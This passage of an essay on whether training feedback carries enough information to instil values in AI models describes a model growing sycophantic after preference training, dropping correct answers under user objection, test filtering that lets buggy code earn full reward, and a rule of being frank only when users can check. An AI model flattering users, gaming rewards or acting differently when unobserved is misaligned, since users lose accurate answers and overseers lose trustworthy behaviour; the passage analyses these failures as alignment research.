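However, labels don't transmit such a list directly. A developer could send a concept in 20 bits only if the developer and the model shared a numbering of the concepts. A developer who can only compare answers would have to find 20 comparisons that each rule out half of the remaining candidates, and comparisons on ordinary prompts rule out far fewer. Human values also may not reduce to a weighted list. People disagree about what honesty requires when a dying patient asks how his estranged son is doing, and no weight on "honesty" answers that question. Even if a developer succeeds in pointing to a concept, the model may not act on it.

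The same objection applies to the small-genome argument, because how much information a genome adds also depends on what the receiver already has. The LessWrong wiki page puts the genetic similarity between humans and chimpanzees at around 95 per cent. A receiver who already had the chimpanzee genome, and could grow an animal from it, would find most of the human genome redundant, so describing a human being to them would take much less than 775 megabytes.

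### Evolution had no human values to hit

Tossing a coin 20 times can produce 1,048,576 different strings of heads and tails, so any particular string has less than one chance in a million of coming up. If somebody names a string in advance, getting it takes about a million attempts on average, or 20 bits of guidance, one for each toss. If any string will do, the first attempt succeeds without guidance.

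The evolution of human values fits the second situation. Selection favoured traits that left more descendants, and nothing specified beforehand that people should pity strangers, enjoy music or resent unfair shares. With somewhat different predators or a different climate, our ancestors might have had less pity and more disgust, and that would not have been an error, because no particular values were the target.

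Hledík and colleagues make this distinction precise by defining genetic information as only what selection adds to mutation and chance. If a stretch of DNA has 20 sites with two possible letters each, and selection fixes five sites while chance settles the other 15, selection has supplied 5 bits by their measure. A developer who wanted exactly that string would have to specify all 20 sites, which takes 20 bits.

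The genome's small size shows that human drives have a fairly short recipe, given human development and a human environment. But a short recipe for one outcome doesn't imply a short recipe for another, so we can't conclude from the genome's size that a chosen set of values is easy to reach. For example, there are only 1,023 descriptions shorter than 10 bits, so at most 1,023 of the 1,048,576 possible 20-bit strings, about one in a thousand, can have a description that short.

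Developers want values that people can at least roughly describe, and these are probably much simpler than values picked at random from all possible goals. Many developers also want something close to ordinary human decency, which the human recipe produces fairly often. A company that would accept any decent character needs fewer bits to specify it than one that insists on a particular character, because more characters would qualify. But companies also want assistants that accept correction, don't mind being switched off and put the user's interests before their own. Humans rarely have all of these traits, so the human genome is no evidence that the combination has a short recipe.

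The same fault affects some pessimistic arguments from evolution. The millions of generations it took to produce human beings don't measure how much selection human values require, because most of that selection acted on traits such as digestion, immunity and eyesight, and none of it was aimed at those values in particular. Anyone who calls evolution a success because there are eight billion human beings, or a failure because so many of them use contraception, has chosen its target after seeing the result.

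### Feedback about the wrong thing

Random mistakes in feedback are a nuisance that more feedback can cure. If raters accidentally pick the worse answer one time in ten, each label still supplies

1 − H(0.1) ≈ 0.53 bits

about which answer is better, where H is the same function that gave the information in a pass-or-fail grade. Collecting about twice as many labels makes up for the mistakes.

Consistent mistakes are different. Suppose raters compare frank answers with flattering ones and choose the flattering answer 60 per cent of the time. A learner considers two hypotheses, that raters favour flattery by 60 to 40 or that they favour frankness by 60 to 40. On average, each label adds

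0.6 log₂(0.6/0.4) + 0.4 log₂(0.4/0.6) ≈ 0.117 bits

of evidence for flattery. A thousand labels add 117 bits, which leaves no reasonable doubt. The learner has found out the truth about the raters, but if the developer treats their choices as the standard of a good answer, the model will become steadily more certain of the wrong rule.

A real case comes from the 7-billion-weight version of Olmo 3. Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, gave the model factual multiple-choice questions that it answered correctly, then had a simulated user object in one of eleven ways, which varied in forcefulness. The model switched to a wrong answer 12 per cent of the time before preference training and 32 per cent of the time afterwards.

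No rater had rewarded this behavior. For about half of the preference pairs, the developers had taken the preferred answer from a Qwen model with 32 billion weights and the rejected one from a Qwen model with 0.6 billion. Larger models usually write better answers, so this is an easy way to teach quality. But the larger model also gave in to objections 22.5 times as often as the smaller one.

The training pairs contained no clear example of a model giving in. Only 4 per cent were conversations with more than one turn, and in only 11 pairs did the user correct a fact, usually to ask for something the model had left out. Blank and colleagues explain the transfer by the mathematics of DPO. When one model writes all the preferred answers and another writes all the rejected ones, the reward that best explains the labels for an answer y is

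ln(p_C(y) / p_R(y)),

where p_C(y) and p_R(y) are the probabilities that the preferred model and the rejected model would write y. Anything the preferred model does more often than the other earns reward, including habits that the developers never considered. When the researchers trained 15 students on different pairs of teachers, the log-ratio of the teachers' rates of giving in accounted for about three quarters of the variation among the students. Fine-tuning on the preferred answers alone, without the contrast, produced less than half of the increase.

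Counting 1 bit per label also looks odd in this case. Anyone who knows which model wrote each answer can predict every label with the rule "prefer the larger one", so the 125,000 labels contain almost no information beyond that rule. The information is in the answers, which differ between the two models in many small ways. Reversing the rule changes only one bit, but when Blank and colleagues did so, the student gave in 0.6 per cent of the time instead of 35 per cent, though presumably it also learned to prefer worse answers.

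Counting labels can therefore understate how much a model learns from preference data and overstate how much it learns about the intended values. Removing up to 60,000 of the examples that seemed most responsible for the model's tendency to give in had little effect on it. The tendency also stayed about the same after the reinforcement learning that followed, which graded about 230,000 more answers. Those grades carried information, but hardly any of it was about standing by a correct answer.

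Rewards from automatic checks can fail in a similar way. For some of Olmo 3's programming problems, a language model wrote both a solution and the test cases. The developers ran the tests on the solution, kept the problem if the solution passed more than 80 per cent of them, and discarded the tests it failed. This is a sensible way to remove bad tests, but it also removes any good test that caught a bug in the solution. If no remaining test catches that bug, a program with the same bug could earn the full reward, and grading more such programs would not reveal it.

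This fault weakens the reply that more feedback will solve the too-few-bits problem. In Cao's formula, C counts only information about the intended target, so the number of labels is a poor guide to C unless the labels track that target. The fault also weakens careless versions of the too-few-bits argument, because a shortage of bits isn't the problem in such cases.

### Fitting the training cases

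Even if every label is correct and concerns exactly the right thing, the model may still behave badly in situations the labels didn't cover.

Suppose 20 yes-or-no facts, such as whether the user is upset or whether money is involved, describe any situation an assistant can face. There are then 2²⁰, or 1,048,576, possible situations. A rule for when to be frank and when to flatter needs one choice for each situation, so specifying a rule takes 1,048,576 bits if all rules are equally likely. A thousand training cases settle at most a thousand of these choices and leave more than a million open.

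Learners get round this by favouring simple rules. Say the model considers only rules that it can describe in 30 bits or fewer, of which there are about two billion. A rule that gives the wrong answer in 5 per cent of ordinary situations would fit 1,000 randomly chosen training cases with probability

0.95¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 5 × 10⁻²³.

Even with two billion such rules, the chance that any of them survives is about one in ten trillion. A preference for simplicity can therefore make up for a million missing bits, which is one reason neither a child nor a model needs an example of every situation.

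But the calculation assumes that new situations come from the same source as the training cases. Suppose one of the 20 facts is whether the user can check the answer, and in training the user always can, so half of all possible situations never appear. The rules "be frank" and "be frank when the user can check" are both short and fit every training case. Even a million more cases of the same kind wouldn't help to choose between them, but one case in which the user can't check might.

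The capacity of the weights also matters. Olmo 3's pretraining text contains about 140 times as much information as its weights could store, even at 3.6 bits per weight, so the model can't memorise it all. Morris and colleagues found that when text exceeds a model's capacity, the model starts to store less about particular examples and relies more on reusable patterns. The labels and grades used in post-training don't create this pressure, because the weights take up 14 gigabytes, more than 100,000 times the 121 kilobytes of information in the labels and grades. The model could in principle memorise each one without adopting any general rule. In practice it goes through the preference pairs only once, in small steps, and probably uses whatever general rule it already tends to follow. Either way, its behaviour in new situations depends mostly on the tendencies it had before it was trained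 on the labels.

Human drives have the same weakness. A taste for sweetness led our ancestors to ripe fruit for millions of years, but no amount of experience with fruit could have determined what people would do in a sweet shop. This limits the small-genome argument too, because a short recipe that works in the environment it came from may give different results elsewhere. It weakens hopeful replies to the too-few-bits argument even more, because a company may have enough bits to cover everything it has tested and still know little about what its model will do when circumstances change.

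### What is left of the two arguments

The too-few-bits argument survives if it starts from a pretrained model instead of a blank one. Let M be the number of motives that such a model could realistically come to act on, each leading to different conduct in some situation that matters. Let U be the number of bits still needed to settle which of them the developer intends, after the model has made use of its pretraining text and all the feedback. The same standard mathematics that Cao uses then gives

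probability of error ≥ (U − 1) / log₂ M.

With 1,024 possible motives, log₂ M is 10. If training leaves 6 bits of uncertainty, any learner errs at least half the time. If it leaves less than 1 bit, the bound is negative and does not rule out any error rate. Pretraining can make U small without any labels, and a billion labels can leave it unchanged if they fit all the remaining motives equally well. A developer therefore needs evidence that distinguishes the intended motive from its close imitations in situations where they lead to different behavior. Without that evidence, the outcome depends on the model's existing tendencies. In this form, the argument no longer implies that human values are too complex to convey.

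The small-genome argument still holds as a claim about one successful example, humans. The selected part of the genome, at most 64 megabytes, is enough to produce people with broadly human values if they have human bodies and grow up among other people. The drives themselves may take up only a few hundred kilobytes. So a learner can come to care about honesty or fairness without anyone specifying every concept and situation in advance. A developer who could supply the right innate signals and a suitable upbringing might need to write very little by hand. But the developer can't work out from the genome's size what those signals are, or whether values that no human has ever had could be specified as briefly.
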